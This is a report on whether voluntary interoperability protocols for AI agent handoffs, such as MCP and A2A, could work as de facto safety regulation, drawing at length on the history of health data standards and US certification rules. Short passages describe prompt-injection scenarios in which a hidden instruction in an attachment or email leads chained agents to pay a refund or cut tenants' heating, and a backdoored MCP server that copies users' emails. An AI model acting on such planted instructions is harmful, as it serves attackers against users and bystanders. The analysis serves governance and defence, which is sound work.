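# Whether voluntary interoperability standards for AI agent handoffs can become de facto safety regulation

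## What would it mean for a handoff standard to act as safety regulation?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as searching records, sending messages or spending money. Agents increasingly pass parts of their work to other agents, which may belong to other companies. For example, a manufacturer's purchasing agent sends an order to a supplier's sales agent, which books a truck through a carrier's agent. The companies need shared rules for how agents find each other, format requests and identify senders. Two open protocols now supply many of these rules. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent find another and give it a task. No law requires firms to use either. The question is whether such rules could still come to bind firms and reduce harm, as safety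 regulation does.

The question arises now because industry is writing the rules first. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and Google released A2A in April 2025. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) notes that the US Department of Defense funded most of the early internet, while private companies have paid for almost all the agent protocols in use. The companies had a practical reason to do so, since before A2A developers had to write custom code for every new pairing of agents from different frameworks (A2A Protocol, *A New Chapter for A2A*, 2026). Even rivals now cooperate on this, as PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported in November. Legislators are further behind. *Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the term "agentic systems" appears nowhere in the EU AI Act, and argues that the technical standards due in 2027 will have to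 work within whatever the protocols have already settled.

### Tool calls and handoffs

In an agent handoff, one AI agent passes a task to another, along with the task's context and some authority to act. For example, a shop's customer-service agent might receive a complaint about a missing parcel. It can look up the tracking number in the courier's database, which is a tool call because the database only returns an answer. It can ask a fraud-checking agent whether the claim looks honest and use the report to choose what to do, in which case it has delegated a subtask but stayed in charge. Or it can pass the customer and the whole task to a refunds agent and take no further part.

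Developers make similar distinctions but use different terms. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, a guide for programmers, uses "handoff" only when control moves to a specialist agent. It uses "agents as tools" when a manager agent calls specialists but keeps ownership of the reply. Docker, which makes software for packaging and running applications, also reserves "handoff" for cases where the earlier agent is no longer involved, and uses "delegation" when a parent agent waits for its child to finish. The definition above covers both arrangements, because in both, one agent acts on another's request with some freedom about how.

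The information passed along with a task also varies. In Docker's scheme, a child agent gets a clean task description, while an agent that takes over sees the full conversation. *Multi Agent*, the UK AI Security Institute's documentation of a framework for testing AI systems, distinguishes a handoff from a tool call by whether the receiving agent can read the conversation history and add to it. A short description may omit an important warning, and a full history may include text that somebody planted in it.

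Delegation means giving another party authority to act on one's behalf within stated limits. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that this takes more than dividing up a job, because someone must also assign authority and responsibility, and with them accountability for the outcome. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) says that current agent frameworks transfer only control and conversation, and that the firm deploying the agents has to build the rest.

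### What an interoperability standard fixes

An interoperability standard is a published specification that lets systems from different makers exchange data or requests. A protocol is a set of rules for such an exchange. Bucknall and colleagues see no sharp distinction between the two, since protocols often become standards simply because enough people adopt them.

A handoff standard can set several kinds of rules, as a health care example from the National Academy of Medicine's *Procuring Interoperability* (2018) shows. When a laboratory sends a result to a hospital ward, transport rules get the message securely from one machine to another. Format rules put each item in an agreed place, so that the third element of the "observation" segment always identifies the test. Rules about meaning supply shared codes, such as 806-0 for a manual count of white cells in spinal fluid. The Academy adds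 an organisational level, at which a flag for an abnormal result can trigger an alert or even order a follow-up test. The National Library of Medicine's *Health Data Standards and Terminologies A Tutorial* also places consent, trust and legal policy at this level, and no message format can settle those for the parties. Agents that deal with parties they don't know also need identity rules. An A2A agent publishes an "agent card" listing its capabilities and how to contact it, and the other side needs some way to check that the card is genuine.

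A firm can adopt a standard without conforming to it, and can conform to it without being safe. Even adoption is hard to measure. A2A Protocol reports that more than 150 organisations support the protocol, while Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, found only five of 22 AI firms using it. Both figures can be right, because an organisation can support a protocol without using it.

Conformance is whether a product does what the standard specifies, as shown in testing or use. Early evidence suggests that conformance with MCP is poor. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of remote MCP servers, which offer tools to agents. Of the tested servers that had implemented authorisation, 96.6% had a flaw in how they registered new clients, and some of those flaws let attackers intercept authorisation codes.

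Perfect conformance would still leave a gap, because a valid message can carry a harmful request. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a government office where a chain of agents handles citizens' grievances. An attachment contains a hidden instruction to pay a refund of 5,000 rupees. One agent summarises the file, the department's agent treats the instruction as part of its task, and the agent that makes payments receives a well-formed request from another agent in the chain. Tomašev and colleagues describe the general weakness using the "zone of indifference", a term from management theory for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. In a chain from A to B to C, each agent may forward a request because it breaks no explicit rule, without any of them checking whether it makes sense.

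Something similar has already happened with tools. Bucknall and colleagues report that an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark built up trust over 15 versions before its maker added a backdoor that copied users' emails to an outside server. Sending these extra copies didn't violate any message-format rules.

### Voluntary, mandatory and unavoidable

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2022) reproduces the World Trade Organization (WTO) definition of a standard as a document approved by a recognised body "with which compliance is not mandatory". A technical regulation can cover the same product characteristics, and the legal scholar Davies notes that the difference is whether compliance is mandatory. A government can therefore make a standard binding without changing its text by naming it in a regulation, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Agent protocols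 are voluntary, though they may not meet the WTO definition of a standard because the industry consortium that now hosts MCP and A2A has no government recognition. From here on, "voluntary standard" means one that no law requires anyone to follow, whoever wrote it.

That legal distinction misses standards that bind only in practice. *Non State Global Standard Setting* (2015) describes certification schemes that are formally voluntary, but that some firms join because they fear a consumer boycott or the loss of their market position. These firms then face rules and enforcement that resemble state regulation more than a standard they could easily drop.

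HTTPS, the encrypted form of the protocol that carries web pages, went through this kind of change. The internet's standards body published it in 2000, and for years it was used mainly for payments, where the card industry required it. As late as 2017, half of the most popular websites used the unencrypted version by default. Bucknall and colleagues credit the eventual shift to cheaper and simpler certificates, browsers that warned visitors about insecure sites, and a US government order that all federal websites support HTTPS by the end of 2016. Most of the pressure on an ordinary online shop was private, but the state contributed to the shift even in this case, which is about as favourable as any for the voluntary route.

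Official backing does not guarantee adoption either. In the 1980s the European Community, national telephone administrations and vendors including IBM endorsed the Open Systems Interconnection model, a rival meant to replace the internet's protocols. By the early 1990s many of the committees working on the model were coordinating by email over the internet's protocols.

### A three-part test

A standard acts as de facto safety regulation if firms cannot practically avoid it, someone detects and penalises departures from it, and the conduct it requires reduces harm. This working definition is the report's own and has no legal standing.

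Whether a handoff standard is unavoidable depends on what a firm would lose by staying out and whether it could stay in business anyway, not just on how popular the standard is. Network effects make a standard harder to avoid, since each new adopter makes it more useful to the next. But a firm that can still reach its partners through a private connection can ignore the standard, however many companies publicly support it.

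Private parties can enforce a standard if they check whether firms comply and penalize those that don't, for example with a browser warning or a lost contract. *Beyond Training* (2026), which examines ways of governing AI models while they run, doubts that industry can manage this alone, because firms that set the standards they must meet cannot also be the independent authority that makes a certificate credible. *How to Count AIs* (2026) explains why customers will not provide that oversight either. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with its operator and had no chance to check it. Sometimes both sides of a deal prefer not to be identified. Checks also cost money, so even honest firms may prefer not to look closely. A2A adds another difficulty by letting an agent accept work without revealing how it does it. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*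 (2026) finds this attractive for companies that want to keep their internals private, but warns that it makes verification harder and liability harder to assign.

A standard must reduce harm to count as safety regulation. Otherwise, any form that everyone must fill in and inspectors check would count, even if it protected nobody. This test is stricter than the one for laws, since an ineffective law is still a law. The test must also specify which harm, because a standard may prevent some harms and not others. HTTPS, for example, protects against eavesdropping and tampering in transit, but not against a fraudulent shop with a valid certificate.

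Darapaneni and colleagues use assumed numbers to show how a rule about handoffs might reduce harm. Under this rule, no agent may pass on more authority than it holds. Suppose there is an 8% chance at each handoff that a request exceeds the sender's authority. With no check, the chance that the final action falls outside the original authority is 1 − 0.92<sup>k</sup> after k handoffs, or 8% after one, 22% after three and 49% after eight. If a check at every handoff refuses 95% of the excessive requests, the chance after eight falls to about 3%. This calculation illustrates a mechanism but does not measure real systems. The rule also would not stop agents from gradually reinterpreting their goal while staying within their authority, which on similar assumptions affects 34% of eight-handoff chains.

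A handoff standard can be unavoidable and still fail as safety regulation. Suppose that the big online marketplaces for building repairs accept jobs from landlords' agents only in a format called JobPass, so a letting company that needs a plumber this week has no real alternative. JobPass requires the name of the person who approved the job, but the marketplaces check only that the field isn't empty. The company's software always enters "admin", and nobody notices or loses access. One January, a neighbour plants an instruction in an email that leads the company's agent to order the heating disconnected in an occupied block. The order is valid JobPass, so the plumber's agent accepts it and the heating is turned off. The marketplaces did not enforce the naming requirement, and suspending firms for false names would improve enforcement. It would not protect the tenants, however, because even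 a true name would not have stopped the order unless somebody had to ask the person named.

### Why compare agents with health records?

Health information technology has a similar problem. Rival vendors sell the record systems, and patients move between hospitals that bought from different ones. The National Academy of Medicine illustrates the goal with a woman whom an ambulance takes from a county hospital to a trauma centre after a car crash. The hospitals use different vendors, yet the trauma team can immediately see her assessments, treatments and scans. Where systems don't connect, staff copy the data by hand. The Academy cites a study by Fieler and colleagues that found error rates as high as 19% when staff wrote vital signs on paper and then typed them in. A lost or garbled detail can injure someone, much as a missing limit on an agent's task could. The data are also sensitive, so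 controlling who can see them is as important as delivering them.

Health IT also has a long record of both voluntary and mandatory phases. ASTP, the US health department's office for health information technology, describes how the government wrote FHIR, a widely used open standard for exchanging health data, into its certification programme. Because FHIR has been used under both arrangements, researchers can examine what legal force added.

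The comparison with health IT is limited because a health record mostly informs a clinician, who then decides what to do, whereas an agent may carry out the request it receives with no person in between. Agent protocols have also spread much faster than earlier networks. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of over 70,000 potential MCP servers about 15 months after launch, while the internet took roughly two decades to reach a comparable number of hosts. Health IT is therefore a better guide to how firms respond to a shared standard and its enforcers than to whether any check inside a handoff would stop a bad instruction.

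## How did health data standards spread before the law required them?

Hospitals and their suppliers adopted HL7 version 2 for messages and DICOM for medical images although no law required it, mainly because both standards made equipment easier to connect. Most did not adopt HL7 version 3, which was stricter. FHIR spread quickly in the 2010s, but US regulators were already asking for something like it, so it is harder to say how voluntary its adoption was.

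### Version 2 and the price of an interface

In the 1970s hospital departments began buying their own small computers. The laboratory's computer couldn't send results to other departments' computers, so staff went from terminal to terminal. A custom connection cost $100,000 to $500,000 and could take months to build, according to Spronk's *The early history of health Level 7* (2026), which draws on interviews with the people involved. Donald Simborg, then chief information officer at the University of California's medical centre in San Francisco, led a team that wrote a common message format instead. A federal grant paid for part of the work. By 1981 the format linked four systems from different manufacturers.

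Simborg then started a company to sell the idea, but by 1985 it had four hospital customers and was struggling. Its board concluded that the company could not succeed without a standard that nobody owned, and agreed to put its protocol in the public domain. "We weren't trying to be charitable," Simborg told Spronk. In March 1987 the company's customers and their other suppliers met to found what became Health Level Seven (HL7), a non-profit standards body. HL7 published version 1 that October, and by 1990 it had a version 2 that hospitals could use in practice.

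A version 2 message is a few lines of text with separators between the fields. This line, adapted from the National Library of Medicine's tutorial, reports a blood test:

`OBX|1|NM|2951-2^Sodium^LN||142|mmol/L|135-145|N|||F`

It gives the code for a sodium test, the result of 142, the unit and the normal range, and marks the result as normal and final.

HL7's early marketing promised that an interface would cost about $10,000 instead of $100,000, a claim that the big vendors of all-in-one hospital systems thought wildly exaggerated. But they were losing interface revenue to smaller firms, and several joined HL7 to monitor it. Hospitals also began requiring their suppliers to support the standard. A rival effort called MEDIX probably had a more modern design, but it never published a standard. The president of SMS, one of the dominant vendors, said the company would use MEDIX. The medical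 researcher Clem McDonald replied that MEDIX had nothing to use yet, and SMS chose HL7.

HL7 reported in 2024 that 95% of US healthcare organisations used version 2. This is the standards body's own count, and it includes organisations that use version 2 only between their internal systems.

Loose rules helped HL7 version 2 spread. Within a single hospital, the staff and each supplier could agree on which optional fields to send and what the local codes meant. The hospital paid for the connection and kept all the savings, and it didn't have to wait for any other hospital to join. Grahame Grieve, the Australian developer who later originated FHIR, wrote in a comment on the blog HL7 Watch (2011) that version 2 "did well because it gave people loose semantics", and that for the same reason it doesn't scale. Two hospitals with different private agreements could both use version 2 and still misread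 each other's messages.

### DICOM and the buyers who enforced it

Scanner makers had a similar problem. In 1980 hardly anyone except the manufacturer could decode or print the images from a CT or MRI machine, according to DICOM's *History*. The American College of Radiology and the National Electrical Manufacturers Association formed a joint committee in 1983 and published a standard in 1985, then a second version in 1988. Neither version achieved much, despite backing from the profession and the industry. Health Imaging's *DICOM Turns 20* calls the first decade "rather uneventful", with a couple of manufacturers building products. The early versions needed special hardware to connect one machine directly to another. The 1993 version, renamed Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine (DICOM), ran over ordinary computer networks, and every major scanner maker soon began working on it.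 Diagnostic Imaging's *OEM shift to DICOM begins with feelers between competitors* attributes this to customers, who wanted networks to make their departments more productive.

Implementing DICOM took outside help at first. Specialist firms sold toolkits to manufacturers and converter boxes for older scanners, and hospitals typically needed a third-party vendor through most of the 1990s, according to Applied Radiology. The Radiological Society of North America made implementation easier by funding free example software, which exchanged data with equipment from 20 vendors at its 1993 meeting. Almost every radiology device, cardiology imaging device and radiotherapy machine now uses DICOM, according to the DICOM organisation.

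No official body checks DICOM products. Larobina (2023), in *Thirty Years of the DICOM Standard*, notes that manufacturers may leave out parts of the standard and need only declare what they support in a conformance statement. Early products varied so much that they often worked together poorly.

The strongest check came from a customer, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs its own hospitals. The VA found that scanners often left out or garbled the information needed to identify the patient. Diagnostic Imaging's *DICOM Upadate* (1999) reported that the VA drew up a list of required features and planned to apply it to every scanner purchase from July 1999. The Department of Defense endorsed the list for its hospitals too. Many vendors protested that they could not meet the deadline. One required feature lets a scanner fetch the patient's details from the hospital's schedule,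 so nobody has to type them in. Vendors expected 66% of scanners to support it in time, but only 25% of nuclear medicine devices. The VA relaxed some of its requirements to fit what the companies could deliver.

That comes close to safety regulation through purchasing, since an image filed under the wrong patient can lead to the wrong treatment. A government was still the enforcer, but it acted as a customer and could push suppliers only about as fast as they could adapt.

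### Why the stricter standard lost

HL7's members began version 3 in the 1990s to fix the inconsistency of version 2. They built one large model of health information, the Reference Information Model, and derived every message from it. Version 3 came out in 2005 and had enough structure for systems to share meaning as well as text. According to MITRE's *History of FHIR*, it was hard to implement and never spread as widely as version 2.

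Grieve, who had worked on HL7 V3 for years, explained why it failed in Health Intersections' *HL7 needs a fresh look because V3 has failed* (2011). The designers had to do all the modelling in advance because later changes cost too much. The resulting models were so large that nobody could implement them directly without a big programme and highly skilled insiders. Grieve also thought that most of the inconsistency had always been outside HL7's control. Hospitals and countries organise care in different ways, and a tidier message format does not remove those differences.

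In a companion post on Health Intersections, Grieve argued that version 3 had succeeded. Several national health programmes needed more than version 2 could reasonably offer, chose version 3 because there was little else, and made it work. Its format for clinical documents, the Clinical Document Architecture, was also widely used. But these successes owed a lot to governments. National programmes paid for the difficult implementations, and the US government wrote a version of the document format into the criteria for its record-system incentives. Even state backing did not guarantee success. When Britain scrapped its national health IT programme in 2011, CDISC Guru (2011), a practitioner's blog, recalled criticism of the programme's choice of version 3, though the programme had been criticised for many other things too.

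A hospital that adopted version 2 saved money on its next interface. One that adopted version 3 paid heavily at the start for precision that would mostly help once many others had adopted it too. Agent protocols that spare developers from writing custom code resemble version 2 because they also benefit adopters right away. A rule that every handoff must record who authorised the task looks more like version 3, because the sending firm bears the cost and much of the benefit goes to whoever investigates an accident later.

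### FHIR's simpler design

HL7 set up a "Fresh Look" task force to consider what standard it would write if it started again. Grieve answered with a draft called Resources for Health. In *Letter to RFH Readers* (Grieve, 2011), he describes starting from Highrise, a web specification people had recommended to him as simple and easy to implement. He wanted to keep version 3's careful definitions but move their complexity out of the data programmers had to handle. The draft became Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), and HL7 published a first trial version in September 2013.

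FHIR divides a health record into small units called resources. Each one describes a single kind of thing, such as a patient, a prescription or a test result. The sodium result from earlier would look roughly like this:

```
{
  "resourceType": "Observation",
  "status": "final",
  "code": { "coding": [ { "code": "2951-2", "display": "Sodium" } ] },
  "subject": { "reference": "Patient/123" },
  "valueQuantity": { "value": 142, "unit": "mmol/L" }
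}
```

The labels make the record fairly easy to read, and web programmers already use its format, JSON, every day. The "subject" line points to a separate resource that holds the patient's name and date of birth.

Programs fetch resources through a web interface. A request such as `GET /Observation?patient=123&code=2951-2` retrieves patient 123's sodium results from the server, with the same basic method a browser uses to fetch a page. A developer who wants only laboratory results can ignore most of the specification.

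FHIR's designers generally put an item into a core resource only if about 80% of relevant systems would use it. Anyone who needs something else can add it as an extension, without waiting for HL7 to change the standard. *Integrating cancer genomic data into electronic health records* describes how researchers added genetic data this way before FHIR's core included the concept of a DNA or protein sequence. FHIR's designers therefore did not have to model unusual needs in advance, as Version 3's designers had tried to do.

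SMART (Substitutable Medical Apps, Reusable Technologies) also gave FHIR an early use. In 2009, the researchers Kohane and Mandl had proposed that record systems work like smartphones, with apps from outside developers that a hospital could swap. With SMART on FHIR, a doctor can open, say, a growth-chart app inside a child's record without logging in again, and the app fetches the measurements as FHIR resources. The same app can in principle run on another vendor's system.

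In *Our History*, ONC, the federal health IT office also known as ASTP, says that a federal research programme supported work that "led to the creation of" FHIR. That seems to overstate the programme's role, because Grieve's draft came out of HL7's own rethink, and the SMART team rebuilt its platform on FHIR only towards the end of its first grant. Federal money did help pay for the apps that gave vendors a reason to care about FHIR.

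### Argonaut and the fear of an early mandate

FHIR's flexibility let vendors implement it in incompatible ways. In December 2014 the rival health software vendors Epic, Cerner, Meditech, athenahealth and McKesson joined several hospital groups in the Argonaut Project. They agreed to pay for implementation guides, documents that narrow a general standard to exact rules for one use. Geekdoctor's *Kindling FHIR* (2014), a blog post by the hospital technology executive John Halamka, gave May 2015 as the target. The vendors agreed on how to interpret the specification and which standard vocabularies to use with it, such as RxNorm for drugs and LOINC for laboratory tests. They also adopted OAuth2, a common way to give an app limited access without sharing the user's password.

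The government helped set the agenda for the Argonaut Project, although Micky Tripathi, who managed it, presented it as proof that private industry could take the lead, in a launch statement reported in HealthExec's *New Argonaut Project is collaborative effort to drive FHIR standard*. The project responded to two reports by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, and to the recommendations of a federal task force that Tripathi co-chaired. In September 2014 the HIT Standards Committee (2014), another federal advisory body, had discussed having something specific based on FHIR in place for 2017. Health Data Management's *HL7 to Accelerate FHIR Specification* linked the launch to certification for the next stage of the government's incentive programme. Certification here means a formal finding by an authorised body that a product meets stated criteria.

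The project's leaders wanted regulators to wait. Healthcare Innovation reported that Halamka called the work "edgy stuff" and warned against forcing immature standards into the programme's rules. Tripathi later said the group had been especially worried about FHIR becoming a certification requirement before the industry was ready. By 2018 he thought the industry was ready, according to Health Data Management's *FHIR supporters want feds to make the standard a requirement*.

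Supporters of a rule requiring FHIR disagreed about how to write it. Stan Huff of Intermountain Healthcare wanted the government to require FHIR without naming a version, so that the standard could keep changing. HL7's chief executive, Charles Jaffe, couldn't see how a regulation could avoid naming one. Argonaut's guides used Release 2, from 2015. By the time of this exchange, Release 3 was already out and Release 4 was months away. A 2015 mandate naming Release 2 would therefore have fixed in law a version that HL7 was about to replace twice.

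### What the 2019 figures measured

ONC found that by 2019, 84% of non-federal acute care hospitals in the United States and 61% of clinicians eligible for Medicare's main performance-based payment scheme had adopted certified technology with a FHIR interface. ONC matched the products that hospitals and clinicians reported to Medicare against the official list of certified products, and counted a product as having a FHIR interface if its interface documentation referred to FHIR. The last row below shows 100% minus each of ONC's two figures.

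| Status in 2019 | Hospitals | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Had adopted certified technology with FHIR | 84% | 61% |
| Had not, but their current product had such a version | 7% | 11% |
| Neither | 9% | 28% |

MITRE's history gives 87% of hospitals for 2019, but that number was ONC's estimate from 2018 of how many could upgrade.

Most of the 23-point gap between hospitals and clinicians comes from the last row. Relatively few clinicians failed to install an available FHIR version, while many more used a product without one or had no certified product. A handful of leading developers, all of which supported FHIR, accounted for 99% of the hospital installations and 95% of the clinicians'. Much of the decision to adopt FHIR therefore lay with a few software companies, whose customers received it with an upgrade.

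The figures also measure whether organizations have FHIR, not how much they use it. William Hersh, who writes the blog Informatics Professor, judged in *Moving FHIR from Aspirational to Operational* (2019) that real-world use was still small. He could download much of his own record to his iPhone through FHIR, but he could do little with it there except show people that it had arrived.

### How voluntary was it?

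ONC's *On the Road to Cures Update* (2022) observes that FHIR grew before the rules requiring it had fully taken effect. This is true of the rules that required FHIR specifically, but ONC's 2015 certification criteria already required record systems to offer an application programming interface (API), a way for other software to request data, and left the choice of standard open. In 2019, Medicare's incentive programme first required participants to use products certified to those criteria. ONC measured adoption that same year, when those it studied had to have some kind of API.

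The largest vendors chose FHIR because they had helped write its guides and because apps already existed for it. The 2015 certification criteria cannot explain vendors' choice of FHIR, since only 32% of developers were using it to meet them in 2018. The others had either met the criteria another way or not yet complied. Apple, which was not subject to any certification rule, had its own reasons for using FHIR to bring health records to the iPhone.

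Regulation better explains how quickly and widely FHIR spread. In 2016, Congress required certified products to have APIs that made data available "without special effort", and *Beyond One-Off Integrations* reports that most US vendors were using SMART on FHIR to satisfy that law. Without regulation, the big vendors might well have built FHIR interfaces for customers who asked, but it is doubtful that 84% of hospitals would have had one by 2019. Smaller developers had less reason to hurry. In August 2022, five months before the deadline to supply FHIR interfaces, only about 5% of certified developers had updated their products to the new criteria, though those few served most users.

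Version 2 and DICOM are therefore better evidence than FHIR of what a market can do alone, even though a federal grant supported Version 2 and the VA's purchasing power helped DICOM. The industry mostly chose the direction of FHIR's spread, but FHIR spread as widely as it did mostly because of rules that were already in force or clearly coming. In 2020, ONC ended the choice of standard by naming FHIR Release 4 in its certification rule.

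## How did governments make health data standards binding?

The United States made FHIR binding without ordering any hospital to use it. ONC named the standard in its certification rules, and Medicare paid hospitals and clinicians less if they did not use certified products. The European Union adopted a more direct law in 2025 that will require electronic record systems sold there to meet common specifications. Those requirements do not yet apply.

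### From a specification to a hospital's income

HL7 published FHIR Release 4.0.1 as a voluntary specification, and ONC then named it in a US regulation. eCFR's *Application Programming Interface Standards*, the online text of section 170.215 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), lists the standard in a single line. The standard's name and release number are followed by "incorporated by reference", which gives the whole specification the force of the rule.

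Another section, 45 CFR 170.315(g)(10), makes the standard a criterion for certifying products. ONC's *Standardized API for patient and population services* (2025) sets out this criterion, which requires a product to answer requests for a patient's data as FHIR and its US implementation guide prescribe. Developers have to meet it only if they want their product certified under it.

ONC authorises laboratories to test products and certification bodies to issue the certificates, and it supplies some of the test software. Products that pass go on a public list, where hospitals can look up which criteria each one met. The laboratories test a product before any hospital has installed it, and checks after installation have been weaker. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, a study of hospital prescribing software, says the programme's evaluations of installed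 systems "were never effective".

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, penalises hospitals that do not make the required use of certified technology. They lose three quarters of that year's increase in their Medicare rates. Suppose a hospital earns $80 million a year from Medicare inpatients and rates are due to rise by 3%. It would get an extra $2.4 million if it met the requirement, but only $0.6 million if it didn't. An equally good uncertified product would therefore have to be $1.8 million a year cheaper than a certified one to make up for the penalty.

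Certification is voluntary in law, but it became very hard to avoid. ONC still called it "our voluntary Certification Program" in its October 2026 rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Its guide *HL7 FHIR API Criterion at § 170.315(g)(10)* also says that the information blocking rules don't compel providers to install products certified to the FHIR criterion. Yet according to MITRE's *ONC Certification Program*, the vast majority of US record systems have the FHIR certificate because Medicare rewards health systems for using certified software. The financial pressure falls on the health systems, and vendors seek certification to keep them as customers.

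### What the incentive payments achieved

Congress created this link between payment and certification in February 2009, when it passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act as part of an economic stimulus package. At first, the government rewarded hospitals and clinicians for adopting a certified record system and showing "meaningful use" of it, such as keeping an up-to-date list of each patient's drug allergies. The programme had three increasingly demanding stages, and the first set clinicians 15 core objectives, according to *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program*. In 2015, the government began cutting payments to those who did not take part.

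The government paid out more than $30 billion, about $21 billion of it to hospitals. Adoption of electronic health records among non-federal hospitals rose from 9.4% in 2008 to 83.8% in 2015, according to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*. The 2008 figure counts only hospitals whose systems had every function on a specific list, so a hospital with electronic test results but no electronic clinical notes could count as a non-adopter. *The Evolution of Health Information Technology for Enhanced Patient-Centric Care* reports a rise of 87 percentage points for hospitals and 61 for physicians between 2008 and 2021, but its data switch in 2014 from counting systems with certain functions to counting certified systems.

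Adoption was already rising before HITECH, so the totals don't show how much the programme added. The best evidence comes from a study by Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha, described in the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017). They compared 4,268 eligible hospitals with 851 that HITECH excluded, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals, using data from 2008 to 2015. The table gives the average yearly rise in adoption, in percentage points.

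| Hospitals | Before incentives | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 3.2 | 14.2 | +11.0 |
| Ineligible | 0.1 | 3.3 | +3.2 |

Adoption also sped up in hospitals that could not claim the payments, perhaps because of cheaper software or changing habits. Subtracting their 3.2-point change from the 11.0-point change in eligible hospitals leaves about 8 points a year as the effect of the incentives. On this estimate, HITECH accounts for a little over half of the yearly growth in adoption among eligible hospitals after it began.

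The method rests on the doubtful assumption that without HITECH both groups would have sped up by the same amount. Eligible hospitals were already adopting faster, and vendors designed their main products for general hospitals. If eligible hospitals would have accelerated more anyway, the estimate is too high. It could also be too low, since HITECH money helped vendors improve products that ineligible hospitals then bought. Still, the gap is large enough that only a big difference in how much the groups would have sped up without HITECH could account for all of it.

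The $21 billion works out at about $12 million for each additional adopter, since eight points a year over five years comes to roughly 1,700 of the eligible hospitals in the study. The figure is crude because the government also paid hospitals that would have bought a system anyway, and because it required hospitals to use the systems as well as buy them. Adler-Milstein said the study didn't settle whether the money was well spent, though she expected the spending to look worthwhile after a decade of improvements.

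Hospitals that were ineligible for the payments could buy the same certified products, but their adoption rose by only about 3 percentage points a year. Certification alone seems to have had little effect on buyers whom Medicare did not reward. If a government wrote an agent protocol into a similar scheme, its reach would depend on which firms had a large customer or funder that required the certificate.

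### The 2020 FHIR requirement

HITECH had mostly paid for hospitals to keep electronic records. Congress then required, in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, that the data in them be accessible "without special effort." ONC had to decide what that phrase meant, and it did so in its 2020 rule through the (g)(10) criterion.

The criterion covers how apps get access to data as well as how the data is formatted. Suppose a patient wants a kidney-health app to follow her blood tests. The app's developer reads the record system's technical documentation, which the vendor must publish on an open web page, and registers the app with the system's authorization server. The patient signs in and approves the app's request for access. The server then gives the app a token, which works as a temporary pass. If the app can store a secret securely, it also gets a refresh token that lasts at least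 three months, so she doesn't have to sign in every time. The app can then fetch her results over an encrypted connection. If she changes her mind, she can tell the hospital to end the app's access, and the server must be able to do so.

ONC (2020) set a specific standard for nearly all of these steps. The SMART App Launch guide governs approval, and OpenID Connect governs sign-in. The US Core implementation guide specifies how to represent the data in FHIR, and the United States Core Data for Interoperability (USCDI) lists the data the system must make available. Similar rules let a hospital export records for a whole group of patients.

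In effect, the patient delegates limited authority to a program, which has to prove that authority at each request, and she can withdraw it. Before 2020 a vendor could leave those protections out, but now it can't get the certificate without them. However, the criterion covers only reading data. A certified product does not have to let an outside app order a test or change a prescription, which is the kind of request that makes agent handoffs risky.

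ONC's October 2026 rule gives moving "beyond read-only interactions" as an aim for future requirements. It mentions MCP as a newer standard that developers might combine with FHIR, but does not require it. The Cures Act's wording on interfaces also covers "successor" technology and standards, which could allow ONC to require something newer than FHIR later.

### How the law copes with ageing standards

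Stan Huff had hoped for a mandate that named no version of FHIR, but a rule that incorporates a standard by reference must specify an edition. The Director of the Federal Register, who oversees the publication of federal rules, approves that edition, and later revisions do not become law automatically. Otherwise a private body like HL7 could change legal duties by publishing an update.

With a fixed edition, developers also know what they have to build. In January 2025 the health department proposed security rules that would instead require encryption to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards" and passwords to follow "current authoritative source recommendations". This wording would never go out of date, but record-system vendors complained in the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that the proposal didn't define or name these sources. Developers can't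 be sure they meet a requirement if they don't know which document it comes from. The department has since taken the final rule off its current agenda, which delays it until at least July 2027.

ONC can update its fixed versions in two ways, the slower of which is to write a new regulation. A January 2024 regulation added newer versions of several guides and let developers use either the old or the new ones for a time (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024). The old versions expired on 1 January 2026.

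The faster way is the Standards Version Advancement Process, which ONC set up in the 2020 rule. Each year ONC asks for comments on newer versions of standards and approves some of them. Developers may then certify against the approved versions without waiting for a new regulation. They could first do so in March 2021 (ONC, 2021). The table shows how far the versions in the main parts of the FHIR criterion have advanced.

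| Part | 2020 rule | Required from January 2026 | Newer version on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHIR itself | 4.0.1 | 4.0.1 | none |
| USCDI (which data) | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| US Core (how to represent them) | 3.1.1 | 6.1.0 | 9.0.0 |
| SMART App Launch (app approval) | 1.0.0 | 2.0.0 | none |
| Bulk Data Access (group export) | 1.0.0 | 1.0.0 | none |

According to ONC's *2026 Standards Version Advancement Process (SVAP) Fact Sheet* (2026), a developer that wants to move an existing product to a newer version of a standard must notify its customers and its certification body in advance and explain how the change will affect data exchange. It must then show that the product fully conforms to the new version, and include that version in its later tests of the product in use. Developers could start using the 2026 versions on 29 August, although ONC gave itself until the end of December to update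 all its test tools.

The process is quicker than rulemaking, but it allows more variety. ONC used to treat each year's approvals as temporary. According to ONC's *Advancements in Health IT* (2026), they now stay valid until ONC replaces them. A certified product may therefore use US Core 6.1.0, 7.0.0, 8.0.0 or 9.0.0. Vendors don't have to update every year, but an app developer may encounter four versions of US Core at four hospitals, all using certified products.

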